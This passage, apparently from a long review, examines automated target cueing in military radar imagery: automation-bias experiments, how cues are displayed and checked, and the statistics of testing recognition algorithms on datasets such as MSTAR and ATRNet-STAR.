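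Chen and Terrence infer that students with good attentional control ignored some cues from the false-alarm-prone aid, while the others followed them and benefited because the aid missed no targets. With the miss-prone aid, the students with poorer control apparently relied too much on the absence of a cue. Only 12 students used each aid, and splitting them by attentional control made the groups smaller still. For civilians, the report gives a p-value below 0.05, but the published test result, F(1, 16) = 3.60, corresponds to about 0.08, which is not significant by the usual standard.

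In an earlier trial, Chen and Terrence gave gunners perfectly accurate cues to hostile targets. The gunners found more of these targets but noticed fewer of the neutral ones, which were not cued. Software that marks only enemies can draw attention away from civilians whose presence should stop an attack, even when every cue is correct.

Wickens and Colcombe take a more favourable view of false alarms, concluding that designers have some justification for accepting them in exchange for fewer misses. In their experiments, student pilots kept a cursor inside a rectangle while an imperfect alert warned them of aircraft on a collision course. In each experiment, the standard two-state alert was right in 75% of 80 events, with ten false alarms and ten misses in the first experiment and 16 false alarms and four misses in the second. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less with the alert,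 but they steered better and judged conflicts more accurately.

That conclusion does not carry over directly to a search for rare targets. More than half of the 80 events were real conflicts, so even the alert with 16 false alarms was right 72% of the time it sounded, only slightly less often than the other alert (78%). A launcher search in which 85% of cues are false is a much harsher test of compliance, and neither study tested a false-cue rate close to that.

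### The 70% cut-off

Designers often cite a minimum reliability of about 70% for a useful aid. The figure comes from a 2005 review by Wickens and Dixon, which, according to Chen and Terrence, found that an aid less than 70% reliable was worse than none. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 75%.

The usual explanations of this cut-off are hard to reconcile. Chen and Terrence write that operators often ignore alerts below it, but an operator who ignored an aid completely should do about as well as one without it. Wickens and Colcombe say that people may keep depending on a poor aid even though they would do better without it. Only continued dependence, or time lost checking bad advice, explains why performance would fall below the unaided level.

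For target cueing, the larger problem is that this reliability counts correct silences as well as correct cues, so software that never marks anything is 98% reliable if 20 of 1,000 places hold a target. Wickens and Colcombe equate a reliability of 0.75 with a d′ of 1.35, or a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. If half of the objects were targets, 75% of such an aid's cues would be right. If one object in 500 were a target, only 0.6% would be right. By the rule, this aid would still be borderline useful, even though it would be hopeless for finding targets that rare.

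Individual experiments roughly fit a threshold in this region when targets are common. In a ship-identification trial that See and colleagues summarise, aids that named 70% or 90% of the ships correctly improved accuracy significantly, and an aid that was right half the time did not. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found a benefit from aids that were 85% and 96% reliable. See and colleagues suggest that their own software gave no overall benefit because its 67% hit rate was slightly too low. The 2005 review used a different measure, however, so the closeness of 67% to 70% means little.

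Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada chose the aids for a mine-detection experiment with this minimum in mind. Fifty students examined 340 sonar images of the seabed. They first gave their own answer, then saw advice from a recognition system and a supposed human colleague, both programmed by the researchers, and then made a final decision. The system was wrong in 30.6% of trials for every participant. For one group, it gave false alarms in 25% of all trials and missed mines in 5.6%, and for the other group these percentages were reversed.

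Trust in the system declined over the session, but the type of error did not significantly affect it. A likely reason is that the students received no feedback during the main trials. A person who cannot tell which cues are false has little reason to become more wary of false alarms. Students whose system produced fewer false alarms did trust their human colleague more and grew more confident in themselves. The published measurements come from questionnaires, which do not show how often the students followed the advice. In the gunner study, the two attention groups reported similar trust in the aids but used them differently.

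### Automation bias in recent military experiments

Kahn and colleagues tested how readily future officers give up their own judgement. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, which the experimenters attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom had attended university and were no older than 25.

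The cadets changed their answers less often than members of the public in both sets of overall rates that Kahn and colleagues publish (6.5% against 11.6%, and 14% against 23%). Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as switching to wrong advice from the algorithm in an easier round, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer. Members of the public did so in 9% of 1,592 trials. These trials seem to include rounds where the advice was right, because the total is close to the number of all easier rounds with algorithmic advice. If half the advice in these rounds was wrong, the public switched to it in about 18% of the rounds where it was wrong.

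Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets have better-calibrated trust in algorithms than the public, possibly because of their training. But the cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they classified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who can recognise the aircraft. The effect of training is even harder to isolate because the surveys were three years apart and a larger share of the cadets were men (72% against 43%).

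The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the experimenters said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when they said it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of justified confidence. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the experimenters varied the correctness of the advice independently of the description, so advice with the better description was no more likely to be right. A reassuring description can therefore increase compliance even when the system is no better.

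A much larger Israeli study found that military personnel were reluctant to rely on a targeting system, although many legal scholars had expected them to defer to it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

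Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. The comparison shows that participants preferred human sources, but not whether they would have noticed a wrong recommendation, because people can prefer human sources and still approve too many recommendations from both. The gap disappeared with added information, but this doesn't prove that the information improved decisions. Approvals would have to rise for correct recommendations and fall for incorrect ones to show that. The result is also compatible with press reports of quick approvals in Gaza, where operators worked under conditions that a survey can't reproduce.

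### Why the experiments disagree

Expertise, whether in the task or in AI, explains part of the disagreement. Skill at the task gives people something to check a cue against. Chen and Terrence cite research by Lee and Moray, who found that operators tend to work manually when they trust themselves more than the automation. This could explain the cadets' independence. Knowledge of AI seems to have a less consistent effect. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people with a little knowledge of AI are more prone to automation bias than those with more. Neither kind of expertise guarantees good use of cues, since the Israeli analysts found fewer targets with poor cues than with none.

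Workload determines whether an operator can check the cues. See and colleagues' volunteers could spend 14.5 seconds on an image with four useless boxes, but a gunner who is also steering a robot cannot spend that long. In Chen and Terrence's trial, students with poorer attentional control seemed to depend more on the miss-prone aid as the robot task became harder, though the groups were too small to confirm this. A short deadline alone may matter less, since varying the time limit from two to eight seconds had no effect on accuracy in the ship-identification trial.

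The length of exposure may be the most important difference between these experiments and operational use. Sessions in See and colleagues' study lasted about an hour and a half, the gunner trial about an hour without training, and the West Point survey a median of 12 minutes. Most also used aids that were often wrong, which gives people little chance to become complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with aids of consistently high accuracy than with aids whose accuracy varied. Wickens and colleagues accordingly studied the first failure after a long run of correct performance. People's distrust of a mediocre aid during one session is therefore weak evidence of how they will treat a very good one after months of use.

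Whether operators were told how accurate the cues were helps explain why some adjusted to cue quality and others did not. The Israeli analysts knew the cue precision and changed their criterion accordingly. The students in the mine-detection experiment knew neither the error rate nor the correct answers, and their trust in the system did not depend on which errors it made. Setter and colleagues therefore recommend giving analysts valid figures for cue precision. They also expect a separate confidence level for each object to improve performance, because analysts could then relax their criterion only for the strongest cues.

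The word "valid" matters because operators in the field rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong and may have little else to go by. Suppose an analyst believes that 80% of cues are right, but the search produces 18 true cues and 100 false ones, a precision of 15%. At the acceptance rates in the Israeli experiment, the analyst would accept about 13 of the true cues and 27 of the false ones. With the stricter criterion that analysts in that experiment used on the same scenes without cues, the analyst would accept about 10 and 18. Overestimating the precision would thus lead the analyst to accept fewer than three more true cues and nearly ten more false ones.

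## How to display cues and have them checked

Setter and colleagues recommend giving operators valid figures for cue precision, and the display is the obvious place to show those figures. The display's designers also decide how many cues operators see, how much they learn about each one, and whether they see the image before the cues. Researchers have tested some of these choices in experiments, while other choices are based on operators' opinions or on reasoning.

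### How many cues to show

Limiting the number of cues by the time available for checking is more useful than applying the early studies' limit of four boxes per image. At its low threshold, the invented detector produces 118 cues an hour, 18 of them on targets. If a full check takes two minutes, one operator can complete only 30 an hour. The display should put the 24 cues that also pass the high threshold first, because they include 14 of the 18 targets. The other 94 include four targets, or about one in every 24 cues. Deleting these cues would lose those four targets, so it is better to keep them as fainter marks that the operator or a colleague can check when time allows.

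Irvine (2010), in *Human-guided visualization enhances automated target detection*, proposes a display that changes as the analyst works. The analyst can quickly settle obvious targets and false alarms, and the software uses those decisions to update how it presents the remaining cues. The same decisions could retrain the detector, but Irvine considers this appropriate only when future images will closely resemble the current ones. Viewing angle, resolution, clutter and confusers often change between collections. If an analyst mistakes a wreck for a target, the updated display may move similar wrecks up the list.

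### A plain box, a name or a likelihood

If engineers have calibrated the scores for the area, marking cues with two kinds of box would separate the top group, which is right 58% of the time, from the rest, which are right 4% of the time.

Aircrew on the E-8C, a US radar aircraft that watches vehicles on the ground, asked for something similar after trying a cueing system in 1997. *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense* (Riegler, Stewart and colleagues, 1998) reports that the software boxed mobile launchers and labelled them "TEL UP", "TEL DOWN" or "TEL OFF", depending on whether the missile was raised, stowed or absent. It showed the probability only in a separate window. Three of the four operators wanted it next to the cue, as a simple number such as 0.80. None thought the cues cluttered the screen, but one of the three who rated workload thought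 every type of information had increased it. These are four people's preferences, and they don't show whether moving the number would improve decisions.

Riegler and colleagues also recommend a single colour scheme for all workstations, because operators look at more than one screen. They recommend a different shape for each level of detection. For colours, they suggest the usual red, yellow and green, but red labels were hard to read on the grey radar images. Green usually means that all is well, so on a targeting display someone could take it for permission to fire.

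In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), US Army researchers compared two styles of cue, neither of which showed a likelihood. Forty soldiers in virtual-reality headsets guarded a checkpoint and judged from the camouflage pattern whether an approaching soldier was a friend or an enemy. Depending on the block of trials, the approaching soldier had a yellow box, a soft yellow glow or no mark. In the blocks with marks, three or four of the roughly ten civilians in view were also wrongly marked. Participants also had to report another civilian, who appeared unmarked at a window.

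Studies in radiology had found that conspicuous marks can draw attention away from unmarked abnormalities, and the researchers hoped that a glow would do this less. Neither style had a clear effect on friend-or-enemy errors or on how often soldiers reported the civilian, which was 87.5% overall. The only sign of a difference was to the glow's disadvantage, since soldiers using it reported 90% of civilians who appeared at random times but only 81% of those who appeared while they were looking at the approaching soldier. They also found the glow more frustrating than no mark (45 against 36 on a workload questionnaire), and several complained of eye discomfort, possibly because the glow flickered.

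This is weak evidence that boxes are harmless. The civilian appeared in 80% of trials, always in one of the same four windows, so the soldiers knew where to look and had good reason to look there. In the radiology studies, the problem was greatest when targets were rare.

The team next displayed the estimated probability of an enemy above the box. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) used a bar or a row of ten dots that filled up as the probability rose. The simulated estimate changed ten times a second and grew more accurate as the soldier approached. They expected fewer errors, especially with the dots, because people understand "eight out of ten" more easily than a percentage. Data from 29 soldiers gave little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate.

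The displays may have changed which errors the soldiers made. With only a box, they were cautious about calling a target in an unambiguous uniform an enemy. When they did so for a target that had started far away, they were mistaking a friend for an enemy 18% of the time (uncertainty range 6 to 34%), compared with 33% (20 to 47%) with the dots. The ranges overlap, so the increase isn't firmly established. The figure for the bar is unusable because the printed average of 39% lies outside its uncertainty range of 1 to 22%. Gardony and colleagues infer that soldiers trusted the display more when the target was hard to see. That trust may have been misplaced, since they answered after 3.3 seconds on average, early in the approach, when the estimate was least accurate.

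A graded display can also make people use a good aid less well. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had only 18 graduate students search X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items, a very different setting from a radar search. Of the images, 30% contained a forbidden item. The aid was right in 70, 80 or 90% of images, with six students at each level, and the students knew how reliable their aid was. In one format it gave the message "Danger" or "Safe", and in another it could also give "Warning" or "Possible safe" when it was less certain.

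With the 90% aid and two messages, the students reached a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.8, slightly better than the aid alone at 2.56. With four messages they reached only 1.87, although the four messages gave them more information. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion. But the two middle messages appeared on only 16 of every 100 images. A student who followed the confident messages and read both middle ones as their opposites would still have had a d′ of about 2.2, so the students probably overruled some confident messages too.

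Zhou recommends graded messages for less reliable aids and two messages for highly reliable ones. The performance data support only the second recommendation, since the formats did not differ significantly at 70 or 80% reliability. The case for graded messages at 70% comes from ratings and interviews, in which students wanted more information about an aid they expected to fail. The result at 90% needs repeating because each group had six students.

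The wording of such messages depends on how common targets are. In the graded format, the 90% aid's "Danger" message was right in 24 of 27 cases. With the same error rates but only one target among 500 objects, it would be right in fewer than 4% of cases. For rare targets, it is safer to show how often the message was right under similar conditions, such as "about 1 in 25", than to use a word. Engineers need to revise that figure when the search moves to a different area.

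### One best match or several

Entin, Entin and Serfaty's 1996 experiment compared three kinds of supporting information. According to See and colleagues, each scene contained seven to ten black silhouettes on a white background, distorted to imitate sensor noise. Volunteers could ask for more information about any object the aid had marked. One version gave the closest matching target, another added a confidence rating, and a third gave the three closest matches in order. The aid marked 90% of targets in every version. Its accurate form also marked 10% of the other objects, and its inaccurate form 40%.

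Volunteers did better with every version of the aid than without it. Of the three versions, the list of three matches gave the best results when the aid was accurate and the worst when it was inaccurate. Most volunteers said they would prefer the single match with a confidence rating if they were under severe time pressure.

See and colleagues do not explain why the ranking reversed. When the aid has marked a harmless object, a list of three target types may give the volunteer three reasons to accept it. The inaccurate aid would have produced four times as many of these misleading lists. If so, the content of the list matters as much as its length. "T-72, T-80, T-90" identifies the object as a tank, whereas "launcher, crane lorry, bus" shows the operator that the software can't determine whether the object is military or civilian. A classifier can produce the second list only if its library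 includes civilian types.

Entin and Entin repeated the experiment in 1997 with the single match and confidence rating. The aid again improved accuracy, and the accurate form led to more hits and fewer false alarms than the inaccurate one. But decisions took about 25% longer with either form than without an aid. See and colleagues suggest that volunteers may have needed the added time to call up the extra information. Printing that information beside every mark would save that step but could cover the image with text.

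### Sound, vibration and an off switch

A sound or vibration can alert an operator who is looking elsewhere, but it gives a less exact position than a box on the screen and does not remain until the operator has time for it. At 118 cues an hour, it would interrupt the operator about every 30 seconds. It is better suited to rare and urgent warnings, such as a launcher with its missile raised. This advice rests on reasoning rather than trial evidence. Chen and Terrence's gunner trial used a vibration and a red dot together, so its results cannot show what either contributed.

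There is more agreement about letting operators hide cues. Riegler and colleagues recommend a simple on/off switch in the menu, and one of their operators praised the option to show or hide the symbols. Hiding the cues gives a clear view of the object and its surroundings, but an operator who leaves them off will miss new ones, so the screen should indicate when it is hiding any.

The opposite arrangement hides everything the software has not marked. Zhou included a format that dimmed and hid images judged "Safe", so students rechecked only those marked "Danger". Students with the 90% aid gave this format their highest trust ratings, although it would hide three of every 30 forbidden items. Students with the 70% aid, which would hide nine of every 30, called the format unacceptable. A cueing system that lets operators inspect only the marked places works the same way.

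### Looking before or after the cue

Seeing the cue first biases how operators look at the image, because a box gives them a strong reason to expect a target. In a pilot experiment reported in *Situation awareness and human performance in target recognition* (Entin, Entin and colleagues, 1995), expectations created by the context raised observers' false-alarm rate. Participants in the mine-detection and West Point experiments answered before they received advice, so the results may not hold for operators who see the cue first.

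It is impractical for analysts to search a whole area before seeing the cues, because nobody can examine 500 square kilometres of radar imagery an hour without help. But a second analyst can confirm individual cues this way. The analyst receives a small piece of the image without the box, score or name, and writes down what it shows before seeing the cue. Some of the pieces should come from areas the software did not mark. Otherwise the analyst knows that the software picked out every piece, and much of the expectation of finding a target returns.

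### A checking procedure

The steps below start with the age of the data, because that check takes seconds and can make the others pointless.

| Step | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Check the age of the data | A vehicle that has left, or another in its place | An old image with a new time stamp |
| Look independently | Clutter and wrong names that a trained person recognises | An object that looks like a target in this image |
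| Use a second sensor | An object that resembles a target to one sensor only | A truck that resembles a target to both |
| Search for signs of civilian use | A correctly named vehicle that is not a lawful target, and people near it | People under cover, or who arrive later |
| State a reason for accepting | Approval based only on the cue | A plausible reason that is wrong |
| Make rejection easy | Acceptance because rejecting takes longer | A real target rejected in haste |

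Operators can do the first check only if the measurement time stays with the image when someone passes it on. Such details are easily lost. On the E-8C, cropping a picture to save it removed the target's latitude and longitude, so the recipient could not have checked the location from it.

Analysts have to search for civilians as a separate task, because cues do not mark them. A person is smaller than one pixel in the Florida radar images, so people may be present even when an image shows none. Analysts need other images, observation over time, and information about who uses the road or building. People under pressure may also lean towards seeing a threat. In the 2022 Army trial, soldiers misjudged 31% of friends and 15% of enemies, and the higher error rate for friends came from the ambiguous uniforms.

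An operator's reason for accepting a cue should name evidence other than the cue and its score, such as a raised missile in the infrared image. A reason supplied by the software is a poor substitute. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) gave volunteers an imperfect aid that highlighted whichever of six simulated ships was most likely to be hostile. The aid improved accuracy and speed, but half of the volunteers were also told why it had highlighted a ship, and this made little difference to their performance. Asking operators for their own reason may not reduce errors either, but it gives the commander a claim to check.

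Rejecting a cue should take no more steps than accepting it, and a cue that nobody has accepted or rejected should count as unconfirmed. If the software treats a lack of response as approval, a busy operator approves cues without looking at them.

### How many false alarms a human check removes

Having one person check the cues removes many false alarms, but far from all. Even if the checker applied the stricter criterion that the Israeli analysts used when unaided, about 18 of the 100 false cues in the example would get through.

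Adding a second analyst helps less when the same objects mislead both. Suppose that 15 of the false cues mark objects that look just like a launcher in this image, and that every analyst accepts 90% of these and 5% of the other 85. One analyst then accepts about 18 false cues, two analysts examining the same image both accept about 12, and three all accept about 11. If two analysts made independent errors, both would accept only about three. Most of the remaining errors come from the image, so having more people look at it hardly helps. Requiring agreement could also lose more of the real launchers.

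The same problem arises with a fused symbol. If the software used an infrared image to confirm a radar cue, an operator who opens that image and finds a warm vehicle has mostly repeated the software's observation. The operator adds evidence only by noticing something the software did not use, such as a row of passenger windows. A commander who then approves the symbol on the operator's word adds no evidence. A new image from another direction is a better check, and so is a report from someone who can see the vehicle, provided that neither source has simply passed on the original cue.

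Every check also takes time. Suppose a first look takes ten seconds, and the roughly 28 cues that pass it each need two more minutes for the other steps. One operator needs about 76 minutes for each hour of radar imagery and is nearly 50 minutes behind after three hours. A launcher can leave within five minutes of firing, so in the later checks the operator would be examining places the vehicles had left long before. The unit has to add operators, search less ground, or raise the threshold and accept more misses.

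Hurrying operators may make them less accurate. In the second of the Army's two virtual-reality experiments, points and the risk that a trial would end suddenly cut the average decision time from 15.7 to 3.3 seconds. Soldiers misjudged 27% of unambiguous uniforms in that experiment, compared with 6.6% in the first. The soldiers, the distances and the method of calculation also differed, so haste may explain only part of the increase. Gardony and colleagues present the faster decisions as more realistic.

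If supervisors know the cue precision for an area, they can count acceptances to detect when operators are approving cues without properly checking them. For example, if only 18 of 118 cues mark targets, an operator who has accepted 60 has approved at least 42 false ones.

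## Testing the cueing algorithm

Supervisors can know the cue precision for an area only if someone has measured how the software performs in the conditions there. Many published scores don't help them, because the test images were too easy or too similar to the training images.

### Planning the test and collecting images

Testers should begin by listing the conditions in which a unit will use the software. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes a public test package that the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2003. The paper groups these conditions by target, sensor and environment. Target conditions include the version of the vehicle, added equipment such as fuel barrels or reactive armour, and the position of the turret and hatches. A 90% hit rate on launchers in open farmland with their missiles stowed can't be assumed to hold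 for launchers among trees with their missiles raised.

The testers then need images for which they know the position and type of every vehicle in the scene. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that 14 people spent about four months labelling their radar images, using deployment records and optical photographs. They could not label some vehicles because trees or buildings hid too much of them. If testers drop such vehicles, the hit rate will be too high because the hardest targets are not counted. A vehicle in the scene should count as a target even if nobody can see it in the image.

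The test images should include confusers and many whole scenes with no target, because measuring false alarms per square kilometre requires a large area of ordinary ground. The Air Force package has ten test missions of 120 small images each, and even the "target-poor" mission has targets in 30% of its images. Its only confusers are a truck, a bulldozer and a metal test object. Its clutter images are about 1,160 patches that a first-stage detector had flagged as target-like in 100 large scenes. The package therefore tests only the second stage of a cueing system and cannot be used to find targets that the first stage misses.

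Testers should keep entire vehicles and sites out of the training data. If they hold back only some images, the network can recognise a particular vehicle or field it has already processed. The files can also reveal the answer. Wise and colleagues removed details from the file headers that would not be available in service, and told users not to exploit what they knew about where and when the data was collected.

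Developers should not have access to the test images at all. Ross and Mossing (1999) report that understanding of independence in evaluation matured during the US programme behind the MSTAR radar images. Reusing a test set can inflate scores. If developers test 20 versions of their software on the same 50 targets, and every version has a true hit rate of 85% with unrelated misses, the best version will typically score about 94% by luck. That version would score about 85% on fresh targets.

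### Fixing the scoring rule

Before the test, someone has to decide how near a cue must be to a target to count as a hit, and how to count a second cue on the same target. Suppose the software places 30 cues in an area with 20 launchers. Fifteen launchers have a cue within 10 metres, three more have one within 40 metres, and two have none. Of the other 12 cues, four are duplicates and eight are on clutter.

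If cues within 40 metres of a target count as hits and duplicates are ignored, the 30 cues give a hit rate of 90% with eight false alarms. If the limit is 10 metres and duplicates count as false alarms, the same cues give a hit rate of 75% with 15 false alarms. A vendor who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results can choose the one that gives the better figures.

The limit should depend on how the unit will use the cue. An error of 40 metres may be harmless if the cue directs a camera that covers 100 metres of ground, but it is too large when other vehicles stand nearby. The vehicles in the Florida images stood so close together that, under a 50-metre limit, a box on the confuser truck would usually count as a hit on the launcher. Each cue should count towards one target at most, and testers should report duplicates separately, because they take up the operator's time but lead to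 the right place.

Wise and colleagues avoided these questions by having the software judge one small image at a time. Their scores therefore do not measure how accurately it places its cues.

### Why near-perfect scores on MSTAR mislead

More than half of the studies of radar target recognition still rely on the MSTAR dataset, according to Liu and colleagues, although its images were taken on flights over Alabama in 1995 and Florida in 1996. In the usual test, called the standard operating condition, a network trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and then classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks score about 99% on this test.

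The extended operating conditions are harder because they change the depression angle by more, or use a different version of the vehicle, different equipment or a turned turret. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, pointed out that software that matches images against measured examples is limited to the conditions in its reference library. Networks that learn from examples have a similar limitation. The public MSTAR images can test this only partly, since they include just four of the ten vehicle types at depression angles of 30 and 45 degrees.

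A high score in the standard test is weak evidence that a network can recognise a vehicle type, because the training and test images show the same individual vehicles. MSTAR has images of only one vehicle for eight of its ten types. The image counts in Shaya's version of the test match those Wise and colleagues list for 14 vehicles, all of which appear in both the training and test sets. The network therefore had to recognise a particular T-62 tank from an angle two degrees lower than in training, which is much easier than recognising a different T-62.

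The vehicles' surroundings are also similar in both sets, so Shaya's network could identify 73% of the vehicles even after they had been blanked out. Researchers had warned of this since 2004. When Shaya instead blanked out everything outside a square around the vehicle, accuracy was 98.5%. The vehicle alone is enough for a high score, but an ordinary MSTAR result doesn't show whether a network relied on it.

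Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, adds that every image contains a single vehicle near the centre, with little clutter. Such images don't test whether a network can separate two vehicles parked together. Milligan's own network scored 93% overall on seven MSTAR classes, but even there it recognised only 82% of images of the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, and 28% of the images it labelled as a bulldozer showed something else.

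Milligan reports that the same network scored only 41% on data from ATRNet-STAR, the newer collection by Liu and colleagues, and attributes the drop to off-centre or rotated targets. The published tables do not support this explanation. The second table lists MSTAR's ten military vehicles, but ATRNet-STAR contains only civilian ones. Four of the ten are also missing from the first table, so a network trained on only that table's seven classes could not have identified them. The results for the ZSU-23-4 also contain an arithmetic error, because the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and hit rate, is given as 0.47 when those two values are 0.33 and 0.46. The test images may have been altered MSTAR images, but Milligan does not say so. Milligan describes the paper as work in progress, and the fall from 93% to 41% shouldn't be cited as the effect of small shifts and rotations until someone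 repeats the test with matching vehicles.

### What happens when conditions change

ATRNet-STAR gives better evidence of how new conditions affect accuracy. Liu and colleagues used a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles and in two radar bands. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The table shows the share of vehicles whose type the networks identified correctly. The last column gives the results for SARATR-X, the network that scored best on the standard test.

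| Difference between training and test images | Best of ten networks | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar band, from X to Ku | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30° | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 45° | 45.1% | 41.2% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 60° | 21.3% | 20.5% |
| Simple to cluttered scenes | 33.6% | 19.5% |
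| Side from which the radar views the vehicle | 29.0% | 26.4% |

The standard test score is a poor basis for choosing a network. The network that performed best on views from new sides had the lowest standard score of the ten, 76.4%, and the one that performed best in new scenes ranked fifth on the standard test.

Averages can also hide a complete failure. SARATR-X's 19.5% in cluttered scenes combines 20.4% in the city, 18.4% at a factory and 2.7% in woodland, which is about as good as random guessing among 40 types. Woodland supplied only about 5% of the test images, so it hardly affected the average. A unit that searches forests needs the woodland figure. *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1997) treats accuracy, robustness and extensibility as separate aspects of performance, so that evaluators have to consider how the test data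 relate to the training data.

Even the standard score probably overstates how well the algorithm would perform on a new flight. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations (combinations of the directions in which the transmitted and received waves oscillate). The standard test randomly assigns 70% of the images to training. If it assigns each image separately, about 97% of the test images (1 − 0.3³) show the same vehicle from the same position as at least one training image.

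The modest loss from a change of band needs similar caution, because the same drone collected both sets of images over the same scenes. A network could still benefit from surroundings it had seen in training. A different radar on a different aircraft would also change the resolution, noise and image processing, and Liu and colleagues have not yet tested different resolutions.

Shaya's experiments isolate the effect of depression angle by training each network on 230 images per vehicle type, however many angles they covered. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Such gaps arise easily in flight. The depression angle from an aircraft at 17,000 feet to a vehicle is about 16 degrees at a ground distance of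 ten nautical miles and about 29 degrees at five. A test report should therefore state the angle of the test images and the nearest angle in the training data.

The loss in new scenes is harder to explain. Shaya's network named 96.8% of vehicles correctly in held-out images from its training scenes and 22.8% in new scenes. Blanking out the surroundings raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%, which shows that the surroundings had caused some of the errors. But accuracy in the training scenes was still 94.7% with the surroundings blanked out, so reliance on the background accounts for only a small part of the loss, although the square left visible still included some ground around most vehicles. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes to it, which would alter the image of the vehicle.

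For a cueing system, finding a vehicle matters more than naming it. Liu and colleagues also tested detectors, and the best mean average precision (precision averaged over thresholds and vehicle types) fell from 95.5% in the standard test to 37.2% in new scenes. A well-placed box with the wrong name counts as an error, so the fall could come largely from misnaming vehicles that an operator would still have found. Each image contains one vehicle, so the images cannot be used to measure the false-alarm rate on empty ground. Most flights took place at night, in light wind and without rain or snow, which leaves other weather untested.

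Tests also need vehicles that are absent from the software's library. The 80.3% rejection rate for unknown targets in *Deep Learning-Based SAR Target Recognition* comes from two collections of ship images, so it does not show how often similar software would reject an unfamiliar truck. Researchers who use all ten MSTAR vehicles as known types can't measure that either, because their library includes the bulldozer and truck that could have served as confusers.

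### How much a test result proves

If software marks 45 of 50 targets, its measured hit rate is 90%, but its true rate could be quite different. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. If the true rate were 78%, the software would mark 45 or more targets in only about one test in 40, and if it were 97%, a result of 45 or fewer would be just as rare. With 450 hits in 500 trials, the interval narrows to about 87% to 92%.

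Reporting results by condition requires more trials, because each condition needs enough of its own. Suppose the software found all 25 targets on open ground and 20 of 25 beside trees. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 86% to 100% on open ground and 59% to 93% beside trees. The software probably does worse beside trees, but 25 trials are too few to tell whether it finds nearly all targets there or little more than half.

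A test without any false alarms leaves uncertainty too. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ per square kilometre, the probability of none in 300 square kilometres is

e^(−300λ)

If false cues occur independently at an average rate of λ per square kilometre, the probability of finding none in 300 square kilometres is e^(−300λ). This equals 5% when λ is about 3 ÷ 300, or 0.01. A test that finds no false cues over that area therefore rules out rates above 0.01 per square kilometre with 95% confidence. A radar that maps 500 square kilometres an hour could still produce up to five false cues an hour on average.

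Requiring zero false alarms can make the test unreasonable. At its very high threshold, the invented detector produces one false alarm per 500 square kilometres. To show that the rate is no higher, testers would have to cover 1,500 square kilometres without a false alarm. A detector with exactly that rate would average three false alarms over that area and pass only one time in 20. A fairer test covers more ground and allows a few false alarms.

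All these calculations assume independent trials. Fifty images of one launcher do not meet this condition, because its shape, its equipment and often its surroundings are the same in each. If the software recognises the vehicle in one image, it will probably recognise it in the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of images by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of images per vehicle and r is the correlation between results for the same vehicle. With ten images of each of five vehicles and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, and the 50 images are worth about nine independent trials. The interval for a 90% hit rate then stretches from roughly 55% to almost 100%.

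A large number of images can be misleading if they show only a few vehicles. MSTAR's standard test contains 196 images of a single BTR-70 personnel carrier. If a network identified 194 of them correctly, the usual formula would give a confidence interval of about 96% to nearly 100% for its accuracy, but only on that vehicle under those conditions. MSTAR has three BMP-2 fighting vehicles. Even if these were a random sample of all BMP-2s and a network recognised all three without error, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would recognise at least 37% of BMP-2s (0.37³ is about 0.05). Raising that limit to 95% would take 59 different vehicles, all recognised without error.

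Ten flights over the same 30 square kilometres provide less evidence than flights over 300 different square kilometres, because the same shed may cause a false alarm on every pass or on none. A test report should therefore give the number of distinct vehicles and sites as well as the number of images.

### What simulation can replace

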